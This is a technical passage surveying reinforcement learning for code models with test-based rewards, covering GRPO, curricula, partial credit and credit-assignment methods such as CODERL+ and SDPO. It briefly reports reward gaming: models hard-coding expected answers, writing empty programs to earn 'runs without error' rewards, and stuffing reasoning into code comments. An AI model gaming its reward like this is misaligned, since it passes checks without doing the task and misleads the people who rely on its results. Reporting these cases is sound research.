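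A fixed collection makes the problem worse, because the model trains on the same failed programs in every pass, even after it has stopped writing similar ones. Anand and colleagues replaced the submissions with different ones for the same problems, which brought the gap back to near zero and raised Qwen 0.5B's best score from 42% to 46%. If the model instead writes new programs throughout training, mistakes it no longer makes soon drop out of the data.

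## Reinforcement learning with test results as the reward

In most reinforcement learning for code, the current model writes new programs throughout training, and the reward comes from running them.

1. The trainer takes a batch of programming problems and gives each one to the model as a prompt.
2. The model writes several complete answers to each prompt. Each answer is called a rollout.
3. A sandbox extracts the program from each rollout, compiles it if necessary and runs it on the problem's tests.
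4. The rollout gets a reward, usually 1 if the program passes every test and 0 if it doesn't.
5. The training algorithm adjusts the model to make the rollouts with high rewards more likely and the others less likely. The next step starts from the adjusted model.

A single training run in *Agnostics* (Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues, 2025) can test 150,000 programs. Most are faulty, and some loop forever or use too much memory, so they run in a sandbox that limits time and memory for both compiling and running. A program that exceeds the time limit gets a reward of 0. The sandbox also stops any program that prints more than 5 megabytes, because a faulty program can print tens of gigabytes within 30 seconds and crash the checker.

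### A gradient from a yes-or-no result

Ordinary training works out how a tiny change in each of the model's parameters would change the loss. Nobody can do that for a test result. A tiny change in the parameters usually leaves the text of a sampled program exactly as it was, and if the text does change, the result may jump from 0 to 1. But the same tiny change smoothly alters the probability of every program that the model could write. It therefore also smoothly alters the expected reward,

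J = sum over all programs y of π(y) × R(y)

where π(y) is the model's probability of writing y and R(y) is the reward from running it. The gradient of π(y) equals π(y) times the gradient of log π(y), so

gradient of J = sum over all programs y of π(y) × R(y) × gradient of log π(y).

This is an average over programs that the model writes. To estimate it, the trainer needs a sample of programs, a reward for each, and the gradient of each program's log-probability. The sandbox only has to supply the reward as a number, and next-token training already computes the gradient. This method is the REINFORCE algorithm, which Williams published in 1992.

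We can check this on the sum task. Suppose that after `range(1, n` the model writes `+` with probability p and the closing bracket otherwise, and that everything else is certain. The expected reward is p, so its slope with respect to p is 1. If p is 0.25, a quarter of the samples contain `+` and pass. Each of these contributes the slope of log p, which is 1/p = 4, and the failures contribute 0. The average is 0.25 × 4 = 1, which matches the slope of the expected reward.

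These individual contributions vary a lot. Subtracting the same baseline from every reward can reduce the variation without changing their average. The reward minus the baseline is called the advantage. With a baseline of 0.25, the passing samples contribute 3 and the failing ones 1/3. Failing samples have an advantage of −0.25, so training now makes them less likely.

### Scoring rollouts against each other

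Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older standard algorithm, trains a second model, known as a critic or value model, to predict the reward and uses the prediction as the baseline. GRPO, which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, does without a critic. It compares each rollout with the others for the same prompt:

A = (R − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

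It then maximises

average over rollouts and tokens of min( r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

where r is a token's probability under the model in training, divided by its probability under the model that wrote the rollout. The clip function keeps r between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If ε is 0.2, making a token in a passing rollout more than 1.2 times as likely as before brings no further gain, which limits how far one batch can move the model. If the trainer uses each batch for only one update, r is 1 and the clipping has no effect. Many versions also subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, measured by KL divergence.

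Suppose 2 of 8 rollouts pass. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each passing rollout has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each failing one has (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58.

| Passing rollouts out of 8 | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
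| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none |

If all the rollouts in a group pass or all fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the group. Every token in a rollout also gets the same advantage, whether or not it affected the result.

Developers often change the formula. In *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the research team at Cursor, which makes a code editor, explains why it doesn't divide by the standard deviation. If all the programs in a group are correct, but half earn 1.00 and half 0.99 because of a small difference in behaviour, dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of +1 and −1, the same as if half the programs had failed outright. The team also removed GRPO's division by rollout length. That division makes the penalty per token ten times smaller for a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens than for one of 100.

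Another algorithm, RLOO, subtracts the average reward of the other rollouts, which gives +0.86 and −0.29 in the worked group. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* reports a pass@1 on LiveCodeBench of 32.2% for RLOO and 30.1% for GRPO, which suggests that the choice of formula has a modest effect.

### Problems of the right difficulty

The difficulty of the problems matters because a group of rollouts provides a training signal only if it is mixed, meaning it contains both passes and failures. If the model solves a problem with probability p, a group of G rollouts is mixed with probability 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G.

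| Success rate on the problem | Mixed groups, 8 rollouts | Mixed groups, 64 rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 6% |
| 1% | 8% | 47% |
| 10% | 57% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 99% | almost 100% |
| 90% | 57% | 99.9% |
| 99% | 8% | 47% |

Larger groups of rollouts make better use of very hard and very easy problems, but they take more compute and may not help overall. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* reports that pass@1 stayed between 31.5% and 31.9% for groups of 4 to 64. Training collapsed with groups of 128 or more, for reasons that remain unclear.

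A training set can also become too easy as models improve. *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepCoder, a widely used collection of problems, substantially improved Qwen 2.5 models but hardly changed Qwen 3 models. A harder collection produced three times the gain within 300 training steps.

One remedy is to have the model attempt each problem before training. Mishra, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026), in *Let Execution Do the Teaching*, admitted a task to one of their training sets only if the model had solved it in one to three of four attempts. This rule takes little compute but is imprecise. A task with a 10% success rate would be admitted only 34% of the time, even though a group of 8 attempts at it would include both successes and failures more than half the time.

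#### The order of the problems

Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data*, trained Qwen3-8B on 3,036 problems of a single difficulty at a time. Easy problems produced quick gains. Medium problems took slightly longer but produced comparable or better results overall and higher scores on LiveCodeBench's medium and hard problems. Training on hard problems was much slower because the model rarely earned a reward.

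A common curriculum starts with easy problems and moves on to harder ones. In this study it sped up learning but helped less on the harder parts of the benchmark. A likely reason is that a model's answers become less varied during reinforcement learning, so a model trained first on easy problems has less variety left for finding solutions to hard ones. Starting with medium problems and moving to easier ones gave more balanced results. Starting with hard problems made the outcome depend much more on the random seed, because early learning relied on a few lucky successes.

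Sancaktar and colleagues leave open whether the medium-first order is better than training on medium problems alone. They also measured difficulty by the success rate of a different model, GPT-OSS 120B in its low reasoning mode, so a "medium" problem may have been harder for the 8-billion-parameter model they were training.

#### New problems from old code

More problems don't necessarily help. When Sancaktar and colleagues increased the number of real contest problems from 25,000 to 81,000, performance still levelled off early. They then had GPT-OSS 120B write new problems, each inspired by a piece of existing code. The same model in a lower reasoning mode tried each problem 32 times, and the model writing the problems used the results to make the next version harder or easier, for up to six versions.

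In one example, the first version of the problem was to count the ways to reach a total with dice that show 2 to 6, and the solver succeeded in 87.5% of its attempts. The second version limited the number of dice, which lowered the success rate to 25%. Revising problems this way produced about four times as many usable ones as writing the same number of problems independently.

With the amount of training held constant, adding 20,000 synthetic problems to the 25,000 real ones improved LiveCodeBench results for all three models. For Qwen3-8B, training on the mixture also gave better results than training on the 81,000 real problems on most of the benchmark's measures. Variety therefore seems to matter more than the number of problems. Training on synthetic problems alone matched training on real ones overall, but most of the gain was on easy problems, and performance on medium ones fell.

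The type of task can vary too. Sancaktar and colleagues compared training on 20,000 program-writing problems with training on the same number of problems split equally among four tasks: writing a function, predicting its output, finding an input that produces a given output, and finding an input that makes a test fail. For Qwen3-8B, the mixed set gave a slightly lower pass@1 on LiveCodeBench but a higher pass@10, and better results in mathematics. The experiment doesn't show which of the three extra tasks was responsible, but practice at predicting execution coincided with better program-writing here, at least as measured by pass@10.

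### Credit for passing some of the tests

If no rollout passes every test, an all-or-nothing reward gives no information, even if some rollouts pass nine tests out of ten. An obvious alternative is to reward the fraction of tests passed. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two rewards with all other settings the same, training on 3,521 problems with 16 rollouts each and testing on 403 others.

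| Model and algorithm | pass@1, all or nothing | pass@1, fraction of tests | pass@16, all or nothing | pass@16, fraction of tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6% | 40.9% | 57.6% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0% | 40.8% | 58.8% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4% | 44.2% | 59.1% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9% | 22.8% | 30.5% | 28.8% |

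In the first comparison, the fraction-of-tests reward sped up early progress, but the advantage disappeared. The difference in pass@16 was only about 7 to 9 problems, though it favoured the all-or-nothing reward in all four comparisons. Giving harder tests more weight didn't help. Switching to the all-or-nothing reward after a third of the training gave practically the same result as using it throughout.

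The fraction reward did provide more detailed feedback, since almost half of the rollouts in groups with differing rewards scored strictly between 0 and 1. But a program can pass many tests without being close to correct. Suppose the sum task has four tests, for n = 0, 1, 2 and 3. Version A passes only the first, although it is two characters away from a correct program. A program that stores the answers for 0, 1 and 2 and returns 0 for everything else passes three. In a group with two programs of each kind, version A gets an advantage of −1 and the program with stored answers gets +1, so training moves the model towards storing answers, which cannot solve the task for every n. Li, Liu and colleagues found that partly correct programs in the same group can also push the model in conflicting directions that cancel out.

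Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues had worse trouble with other kinds of partial credit. When they rewarded programs that ran without errors, their models were very likely to learn to write empty programs. When they rewarded passing the public tests, the models tended to store the expected answers.

Graded rewards make more sense for tasks with degrees of success than for tasks where a program that passes nine tests out of ten is still wrong. Many scheduling problems, for example, have no known best solution, but a program can measure how good a given schedule is. *FrontierSmith* (He, Mang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to turn contest problems into 200 open-ended problems of this kind, then trained Qwen3.5 models on them with GRPO, using the scores as rewards. On FrontierCS, a benchmark of open-ended coding problems, the 9-billion-parameter model gained 8.8 points and the 27-billion-parameter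 model gained 12.1. Training on the new problems beat training on ordinary contest problems by 5.2 points and training with random rewards by 7.6.

### From CodeRL to DeepSeek-R1

Reinforcement learning with test results predates the current models. CodeRL (2022) applied REINFORCE to programs collected in advance. *Execution-based Code Generation using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Shojaee, Jain and colleagues, 2023) introduced PPOCoder, which used PPO and sampled new programs during training. RLTF (2023) also sampled new programs, but it dropped the critic and added feedback on the lines that caused errors.

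PPOCoder's reward shows how hard it was to get a useful signal at the time. A program received +1 for passing all its tests, −0.3 for failing any of them, −0.6 for crashing and −1 for not compiling. Shojaee and colleagues considered this too sparse, so they added two scores between 0 and 1 for similarity to a reference program, one for its syntax tree and one for its data flow. As with CodeBLEU, a faulty program that resembles the reference can then score higher than a correct one that doesn't. If version B is the reference, and the faulty version A scores 0.8 on both kinds of similarity while the correct version C scores 0.1 on both, A gets −0.3 + 1.6 = 1.3 and C gets 1 + 0.2 = 1.2.

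According to Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 popularised reinforcement learning with rewards from fixed rules instead of a learned judge in January 2025. DeepSeek also used the method on coding tasks, but gave few details of the data. The algorithm alone probably doesn't explain R1's success, since RLTF had already combined fresh samples with critic-free training. Better starting models probably mattered more. By 2025 they solved many problems at least some of the time, so an all-or-nothing reward produced plenty of groups of samples with both passes and failures. They could also reason at length before answering, which gave reinforcement learning more behaviour to improve.

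### One checker for many languages

Test rewards don't require example solutions, so they should be especially useful for programming languages with little training data. The largest public collection of code contains about 200 gigabytes of Python but only about 2 of Julia and Fortran. However, unit tests are usually written in the same language as the program, so each new language would need its own tests.

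The Agnostics system avoids this by checking only whether a program prints the expected output for a given input. A language model rewrites existing tests in this form, so `assert total(3) == 6` would become the input 3 and the expected output 6. The same checker then works for any language, given a short file with instructions for installing the language and running a program. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues used GRPO to train a separate copy of Qwen3-4B for each of five languages, with 5,369 contest problems and 32 rollouts per problem. These are the results on their multi-language version of LiveCodeBench.

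| Language | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Lua | 11% | 23% |
| Julia | 10% | 22% |
| R | 10% | 15% |
| OCaml | 1% | 7% |
| Fortran | 0% | 15% |

The Fortran model started with a success rate of 0.09% on the training problems. If it had been equally likely to solve each problem, about 3% of groups of rollouts would have contained a success. These few successes were enough for learning to begin. More rollouts passed as the model improved, and it wrote about 11,400 passing programs over the run. The original model wrote 158 in the same number of attempts, so a single round of test filtering would have had very little to train on. Repeated rounds might have done better, but Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues did not try them.

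Distillation achieved much less than reinforcement learning, though the student was also trained on fewer problems. Training on 1,987 Fortran solutions from Claude Sonnet 4, which itself scored 12%, raised the student's score to only 3%.

Much of the improvement came from learning the languages. In a sample of OCaml programs, the share with syntax errors fell from 55% to 35%, and the share that misused built-in functions fell from 60% to 32%. Logic errors rose from 18% to 25%, perhaps because they are easier to see in a program that otherwise works. A language model labelled the errors, so the exact figures are uncertain. The same training did not improve two smaller models, possibly because the problems were too hard for them.

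### Targeted practice in C++

Mishra and colleagues looked for specific mistakes in the C++ programs of GLM-4.7-Flash and wrote exercises about them. For a phone-number exercise, one prompt asked for a full solution and seven asked for a repair, such as fixing code that accepted invalid area codes. They ran each program through twelve checks, scored +1 for a pass and −1 for a failure, and used the average as the reward, so a program that passed ten checks got +0.67.

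On 26 C++ tasks, the original model solved 1.9% on its first attempt. Supervised fine-tuning raised this to 36.5%, and the best version after reinforcement learning scored 45.2%. When the models could try again after seeing the test results, these scores rose to 17.3%, 46.2% and 61.5%.

Most of the rise in first-attempt success therefore came before reinforcement learning, and part of it may be due to a change in the prompts, which later included information about the required interfaces. The 45.2% comes from four selected trials, and six of the 26 tasks were also in the training data. The 95% confidence interval for that result, from 8 to 15.5 tasks, includes the 9.5 tasks the model solved after fine-tuning alone. Training on the phone number exercise may also have had side effects. Success on that exercise rose from 1 in 4 for the fine-tuned model to 4 in 4 after the training, while success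 on an exercise about dates fell from 3 in 4 to 0 in 4.

### Why training runs collapse

Reinforcement learning often improves a model for a while and then makes it worse. Li, Huang and colleagues link the decline to a loss of variety in the model's answers. They measured variety as the share of four-token sequences that occur only once across eight answers to a prompt. If this share started too low, it kept falling and training failed. A sampling temperature of 0.6, once a standard setting, could cause such a failure, whereas Qwen 3 models trained stably even at 1.8.

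The clipping rule can also reduce variety. With ε = 0.2, updates from one batch can raise a token's probability from 50% to 60%, but only from 1% to 1.2%, so an unusual but successful choice becomes more likely only slowly. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, uses a higher upper limit and removes the penalty for moving away from the starting model. In this study, it learned faster than GRPO and reached a higher peak, but then declined during long runs.

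Answers that reach the length limit cause another difficulty. An unfinished program fails its tests, so training discourages the reasoning that led to it, even if that reasoning was sound. Setting the advantage of all such answers to 0 made performance rise quickly and then fall. Li, Huang and colleagues got steadier results by doing this for only some of them, and never for answers that had started to repeat themselves. In small experiments, Cursor's team saw no benefit from ignoring overlong answers, and decided against it.

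With all the changes combined, training raised Qwen3-4B's score on LiveCodeBench from 34.1% to 37.7%, compared with 35.6% for GRPO and 35.9% for DAPO. The choice of method accounted for about half of this fairly small gain. A 1.7-billion-parameter model rose from 16.1% to 23.3%, compared with 20.4% for DAPO. The advertised improvement of "up to 17.6%" is relative and amounts to 3.6 percentage points.

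### Learning to use feedback

So far the test results have only determined the reward. *RLEF* (Gehring, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) also trained Llama models to read the error messages and try again, as a programmer would, on contest problems from CodeContests. If a program failed a public test, the model saw the input, the expected output and what had gone wrong. It had three attempts in all. The reward was +1 if the final program passed both the public tests and a set of hidden ones, and −1 otherwise, with a small penalty for an answer that contained no valid code. Because the program also had to pass the hidden tests, copying the expected outputs from the feedback was not enough.

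The table gives the share of test problems solved with three attempts.

| Model | Independent attempts | Attempts with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.8% | 10.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B after RLEF | 9.7% | 16.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26.2% | 27.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B after RLEF | 30.3% | 40.1% |

Before training, feedback helped neither model much, and they often submitted the same program again. After training, feedback improved their results by 6 to 10 percentage points. The smaller model got worse at independent attempts, so its whole gain came from making better use of several connected attempts.

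When Gehring and colleagues trained the 8B model without showing it the test results, it reached only 10.9%. This is strong evidence that the feedback mattered, but the model without feedback also had to write three programs every time, even if the first had passed the public tests, so it could replace a correct program with a wrong one. A second experiment avoids this problem. The researchers gave the fully trained models feedback from an unrelated problem, but still stopped them once a program passed the public tests. The models then repaired far fewer errors, so they must have been using the content of the feedback.

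Imitation did not teach the same skill. Gehring and colleagues fine-tuned both models on over 313,000 successful conversations collected from the 70B model, but neither improved on the test set. For the 8B model, the successful repairs in these conversations were mostly of another model's mistakes. Fine-tuning also did nothing to discourage repairs that failed.

### Agents that work in repositories

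The same loop extends to work on a real repository. The prompt might be a bug report, and a rollout is a long series of actions in which an agent searches the code, edits files, runs commands and reads the results. The reward depends on the state of the repository at the end.

These rollouts take a lot of compute. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes training on software issues in batches of 16 prompts with 64 rollouts per prompt, or 1,024 attempts per batch. With 64 attempts at a hard issue, at least one is more likely to succeed. NVIDIA also found that training the model on software tasks without an agent's tools improved its results when it later had them.

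Cursor built Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5, an open model with about a trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are used for each token. Cursor continued next-token training, mostly on code, and then applied reinforcement learning in a copy of the environment where customers use the model. The reward covered correctness, brevity and good engineering practice, so it was broader than a test result.

If a task is too long for the model's context, the model writes a summary of its work and continues from there. The final reward applies to the summaries as well, so training favours those that preserve the information needed to finish the job. A further term charges for effort x, a weighted total of tokens, tool calls and turns:

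cost = ((1 + kx)^(1 − q) − 1) / (k(1 − q))

If k = 1 and q = 0.5, the first 3 units of effort add 2 to the penalty, and the next 5 units add another 2. The penalty therefore strongly encourages the model to finish easy tasks quickly but still lets it work for a long time on hard ones. The team also had to watch for behaviour that the reward did not rule out. At one point the model began to put long stretches of reasoning in code comments, and the team added further rewards to correct this and similar problems.

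Composer 2 scored 73.7% on SWE-bench Multilingual, a benchmark of software issues in several programming languages, and 61.7% on Terminal-Bench, which tests work on the command line. It scored 61.3% on Cursor's own benchmark, whose tasks come from the company's engineers and require a median of 181 changed lines, compared with 7 to 10 for two versions of SWE-bench. These scores reflect the starting model and both stages of training, so they don't show how much reinforcement learning contributed. However, Cursor reports that performance on held-out tasks rose steadily throughout reinforcement learning.

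In a smaller experiment, Cursor's team gave three copies of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model different amounts of extra next-token training, then the same reinforcement learning. Models with lower loss on code earned higher rewards after the same number of steps. Three models are limited evidence, but the result is consistent with the idea that better prediction makes good programs easier to find through reinforcement learning.

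For agents, sandbox reliability becomes a serious problem, because a crashed server can look like a faulty program. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) reports that the coding agent's developers cut the share of wrong feedback from about 16% to below 2%. If each rollout independently had a 16% chance of a wrong result, only a quarter of groups of 8 would be free of errors. At 2%, 85% would be. When Mishra and colleagues detect a failure, they give the affected rollout the average score of the valid ones in its group. Its advantage is then 0, so the machine's failure doesn't count against the program.

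## Finding which part of a program was wrong

Even when the sandbox works perfectly, a test result applies to a whole program. Version A of the sum program has 26 tokens, counting Python's own tokens and ignoring line breaks and indentation. The only wrong one is the closing bracket after `range(1, n`, where version B has `+`, but GRPO gives all 26 the same advantage. In a group where 2 of 8 rollouts pass, that advantage is −0.58, so training lowers the probability of `s = 0` and `return s` as well as the bracket. Credit assignment is the task of working out which tokens caused the result.

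Uniform credit is right on average. If six of the rollouts are version A and two are version B, the advantages add up to zero, so their effects on the shared text before the bracket cancel. But real rollouts differ in names, structure and reasoning, often over thousands of tokens, so the blame that correct tokens get in a failing program averages out only over many samples. Better credit assignment could reduce this noise and let a model learn from fewer programs. However, if a method regularly blames the wrong tokens, more samples don't remove the error.

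### Unexecuted lines and partial programs

The simplest remedy is to exclude code that never ran from the update, as Dou and colleagues did in StepCoder (2024). On the test `total(1)`, version A returns 0 instead of 1 because its loop has no numbers to go through. The line `s = s + i` never runs, so it can't have caused the wrong answer, and the update excludes its five tokens. On `total(3)`, however, every line runs, so the method changes nothing.

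Other methods assign credit at the places where the texts of a group's programs diverge. Kumar, Kumar and Gupta (2026), in *Execution-Grounded Credit Assignment for GRPO in Code Generation*, object that a difference in text need not be the cause of a failure. Versions A and B diverge at the mistake, but versions B and C diverge at the first token of the function body, where neither choice is a mistake.

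A process reward model is a separate model that scores partial answers. To train it, people can label individual steps, or a computer can complete each partial program many times and record how often the result passes. If 60% of completions pass after `range(1, n` but only 5% pass after the closing bracket, the drop shows where the program went wrong. The automatic method takes a lot of sampling. The scores may also become unreliable as the model in training starts to write programs unlike the labelled ones.

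Jiang and colleagues tested CodePRM (2025), a process reward model for code, against other methods using Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. CodePRM raised the average score on three code-writing benchmarks from 57.8% to 58.7%, while plain GRPO reached 60.9%.

### Comparing a failed run with a correct one

Kumar, Kumar and Gupta look for the mistake in the program's states. Their method needs a second language model, the debugger, and a reference solution for every training problem.

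1. The debugger reads the reference solution and lists constraints, such as which control flow or data structures to use. The trainer adds them to the prompt.
2. The model writes 16 programs, and a sandbox runs them on the tests.
3. If a program doesn't parse or crashes, the error message gives a location, and the tokens there take all the blame.
4. If a program runs but fails a test, and its structure is similar enough to the reference, the trainer runs both programs on the first failing input. It records their states at corresponding points.
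5. The debugger compares the two traces and picks out the first point at which the states differ. The block of code there takes all the blame.

For a program with advantage A, each token in the blamed block gets A divided by the number of tokens in the block, and every other token gets 0. Correct programs and programs with a different structure keep uniform credit, so each token gets A divided by the length of the program.

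With version B as the reference and 3 as the failing input, the traces agree until both have s = 3. Version B then begins a third pass with i = 3, while version A leaves the loop. The method therefore assigns the blame to the ten tokens of the loop header, `for i in range(1, n):`. If the program's advantage is −1, each of these tokens gets −0.10, compared with −0.04 under uniform credit, and the other 16 tokens get none.

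Kumar and colleagues trained DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B with each method on the same problems and with the same training budget. These are the pass@1 scores.

| Training | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.6% | 65.4% |
| GRPO | 79.0% | 67.4% |
| RLTF | 77.9% | 64.5% |
| StepCoder's masking | 78.7% | 67.0% |
| CODERL+ | 81.6% | 67.4% |
| Execution-grounded credit assignment | 82.1% | 68.9% |

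On HumanEval's 164 problems, the gain over GRPO is about 5 problems and the lead over CODERL+ is about 1. The scores have no error bars, so the order of the top two could easily be due to chance.

The competing methods also had no constraints in their prompts, which could account for part of the gain. A better test is to keep the method and blame a different block. Blaming a random executed block gave 79.6% on HumanEval, and blaming the last difference between the traces gave 80.2%. So the location seems to matter, though again the scores differ by only a few problems.

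#### What the debugger contributes

The default debugger, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, scores 84.8% on HumanEval, so the model trained with it might be learning some of its skill. Kumar and colleagues argue against this using a smaller debugger of 1.5 billion parameters, which scores only 70.7%. The model they trained with it reached 78.9%, far above the debugger's own score. But that model started at 78.6%, and GRPO reached 79.0% without a debugger. The result shows that the small debugger didn't help, but it doesn't rule out that the large one passed on some of its skill.

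The other controls are more convincing. Fine-tuning on programs that the teacher model wrote lowered the score to 60.9%, so imitating the debugger's programs would not have produced the same gain. Using the teacher's judgement as a reward gave 76.3%.

The method applies to programs that run but give wrong answers, which made up about 35% of the rollouts in this experiment. It made training 18% slower. It can also penalise correct programs that differ from the reference. For example, if the reference is version B and the debugger lists a loop as a constraint, version C earns a reward of 0 although it passes every test. Kumar and colleagues say that such cases appear rare, and that a trainer could skip the constraints for programs that pass.

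### CODERL+: failed programs as exercises

Penalizing the loop header in version A makes a model less likely to write it, but doesn't teach the model what the header does. Jiang and colleagues' CODERL+ turns the failed program into an exercise. The model gets the program, an input and the variable names, and has to work out each variable's final value. For version A with n = 3 as input, the correct final values are n = 3, i = 2 and s = 3.

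The final values are much shorter than a full trace but still depend on which branches ran and how often. The sandbox can record them while it runs the tests, so the exercises need no extra data and hardly any extra execution.

Writing a program still earns the usual all-or-nothing test reward. For an exercise, the reward is

number of final values predicted correctly / number of variables in the exercise

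If the model mistakes version A for a correct program and answers n = 3, i = 3 and s = 6, it scores 1/3. The trainer compares each answer with other answers to the same exercise, as in GRPO. Every token in the failed program itself still gets the same advantage.

At first, every prompt asks for a program. As failures accumulate, exercises grow to 40% of each batch. Jiang and colleagues use only programs that ran without an error, and ask only about simple values such as numbers and strings. The model therefore learns less from programs that crashed or went wrong in the contents of a list.

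Training used 27,000 contest problems, with 8 rollouts per problem, and ran for up to 1,000 steps. In the table, the score for writing code is the average of HumanEval, a LeetCode set and LiveCodeBench, and the score for predicting outputs is from LiveCodeBench's execution task.

| Model | Training | Writing code | Predicting outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | None | 57.8% | 60.8% |
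| | GRPO | 60.9% | 66.0% |
| | CODERL+ | 63.7% | 85.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 30.9% | 40.7% |
| | GRPO | 30.9% | 26.9% |
| | CODERL+ | 42.1% | 40.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | None | 33.5% | 31.1% |
| | GRPO | 33.5% | 28.0% |
| | CODERL+ | 43.4% | 34.9% |

With the main model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, CODERL+ outperformed GRPO by 19 points at predicting outputs and 2.8 points at writing code. The exercises are very similar to the prediction benchmark, which partly explains the larger gain. The pattern resembles the CWM ablation, in which execution traces greatly improved output prediction but not software repair.

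The smaller gain is also less certain. On HumanEval, the improvement from 87.2% to 90.9% amounts to six more problems solved. The LeetCode set appears to have about 180 problems, judging by the scores, so the 3.3-point gain there is also about six problems. The LiveCodeBench score rose by 1.5 points. Each score comes from a single answer per problem at temperature 0, and a training run takes about three days, so little is known about how much the results would vary between runs.

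The direction of the effect is fairly consistent, though. CODERL+ also beat GRPO on two further benchmarks, by 4.1 points on MBPP and 3.7 on LiveBench. Kumar and colleagues, using a different model, found a gain of 2.6 points on HumanEval but none on MBPP. The exercises also took up 40% of the prompts, so the model got better at writing programs with less practice at it.

#### Why the exercises might help

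Jiang and colleagues attribute the better programs to a better understanding of execution, but the two smaller gains in output prediction make it doubtful that this is the full explanation. Llama's code-writing average rose by 11.2 points while its output prediction score stayed at its starting level. GRPO had lowered that prediction score by almost 14 points and Llama's HumanEval score from 68.9% to 59.8%. The exercises may therefore help partly by preventing damage from reinforcement learning.

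The results with other algorithms also fit this. PPO alone lowered the main model's average from 57.8% to 54.3%, and REINFORCE++, which has no critic, lowered it to 56.2%. With the exercises, the average rose to 61.7% with PPO and 63.3% with REINFORCE++.

Three ablations support the design of the exercises. Performance fell when Jiang and colleagues drew exercises from correct programs as well as failed ones; those from correct programs turned out to be too easy. It also fell when they prepared the exercises before training, which meant the programs no longer reflected the model's current mistakes. Asking only for a program's output, as CodeI/O does, worked less well than asking for the variables.

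They also trained linear probes to predict a variable's final value from the model's hidden state at the variable's last appearance. The probes' errors were lower for CODERL+ than for GRPO or the starting model at every layer, most clearly in the middle ones. But the mean squared errors were around 0.5 on values scaled to lie between −1 and 1, or a typical error of about 0.7. They probed each model on programs it had written, so if CODERL+ leads to programs with more predictable values, its probes would have lower errors even if the model represented execution no better.

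### Rescoring an attempt with the feedback in view

The error report for version A might give the input 3, the output 3 and the expected output 6. A programmer could guess from these numbers that the loop stops too early. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) presents Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method that tries to use the same ability in a language model. The teacher in SDPO is the model itself with extra information in its prompt.

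1. The model writes several programs for a problem, and a sandbox runs them.
2. For each program, the trainer makes a longer prompt that contains the problem and some feedback. This can be an error report or a program from the same group that passed.
3. The trainer feeds the original attempt back into the model as the answer to the longer prompt. The model writes nothing new. It only gives a probability to every possible next token at each point.
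4. Training moves the model's probabilities without the feedback towards those with it.

Unlike the simple self-distillation that Apple's researchers tested, this uses the results of running the program. For a problem x, feedback f and c as the attempt up to the current token, the loss is

loss = sum over the attempt's tokens of KL( π(· | x, c) ‖ π(· | x, f, c) )

This is the reverse KL divergence used in distillation, with the feedback-informed model replacing the stronger teacher. The trainer treats the teacher's probabilities as fixed during each update, because otherwise the model could lower the loss by learning to ignore the feedback.

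#### SDPO's advantage beside GRPO's

The gradient of this loss has the same form as a policy gradient, with a different advantage. In the version of GRPO without division by the standard deviation, the two are

GRPO: A = R − mean reward of the group

SDPO: A(v) = log( π(v | x, f, c) / π(v | x, c) )

where v is any possible next token, including tokens that the attempt did not contain. Suppose that the error report changes the model's probabilities for version A like this:

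| Point in the program | Next token | Without feedback | With feedback | SDPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After `s =` | `0` | 98% | 98% | 0 |
| After `range(1, n` | `)` | 75% | 10% | −2.01 |
| After `range(1, n` | `+` | 25% | 90% | +1.28 |

With 2 passing rollouts out of 8, GRPO would give −0.25 to every token in version A. SDPO concentrates its signal on the point where the mistake happened and indicates what to write there instead. It gives a signal even if every rollout in the group fails, in which case GRPO's advantages are all 0.

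Hübotter and colleagues give an example that is almost the reverse of this one. Qwen3-8B wrote `range(1, n + 1)` for a function that lists the numbers up to n, and the feedback was not to include n. The model's probabilities changed mostly at the part of the range that had to be removed, even though nobody had shown it a correct program.

The extra computation is modest, because the model can score all the tokens of an existing attempt in parallel. Stability is a bigger difficulty. When the teacher was the current model, and so changed as the model trained, training eventually diverged and the best score was 36.1%. A teacher that followed the model more slowly, as a moving average of its past parameters, reached 49.3%, and a teacher frozen at the start reached 48.8%.

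#### Results and model size

Hübotter and colleagues tested SDPO on 131 LiveCodeBench problems from February to May 2025. Without long reasoning, Qwen3-8B's score rose from 27.9% to 48.8% with SDPO and to 41.2% with GRPO. SDPO reached GRPO's final score with a quarter as many generated programs.

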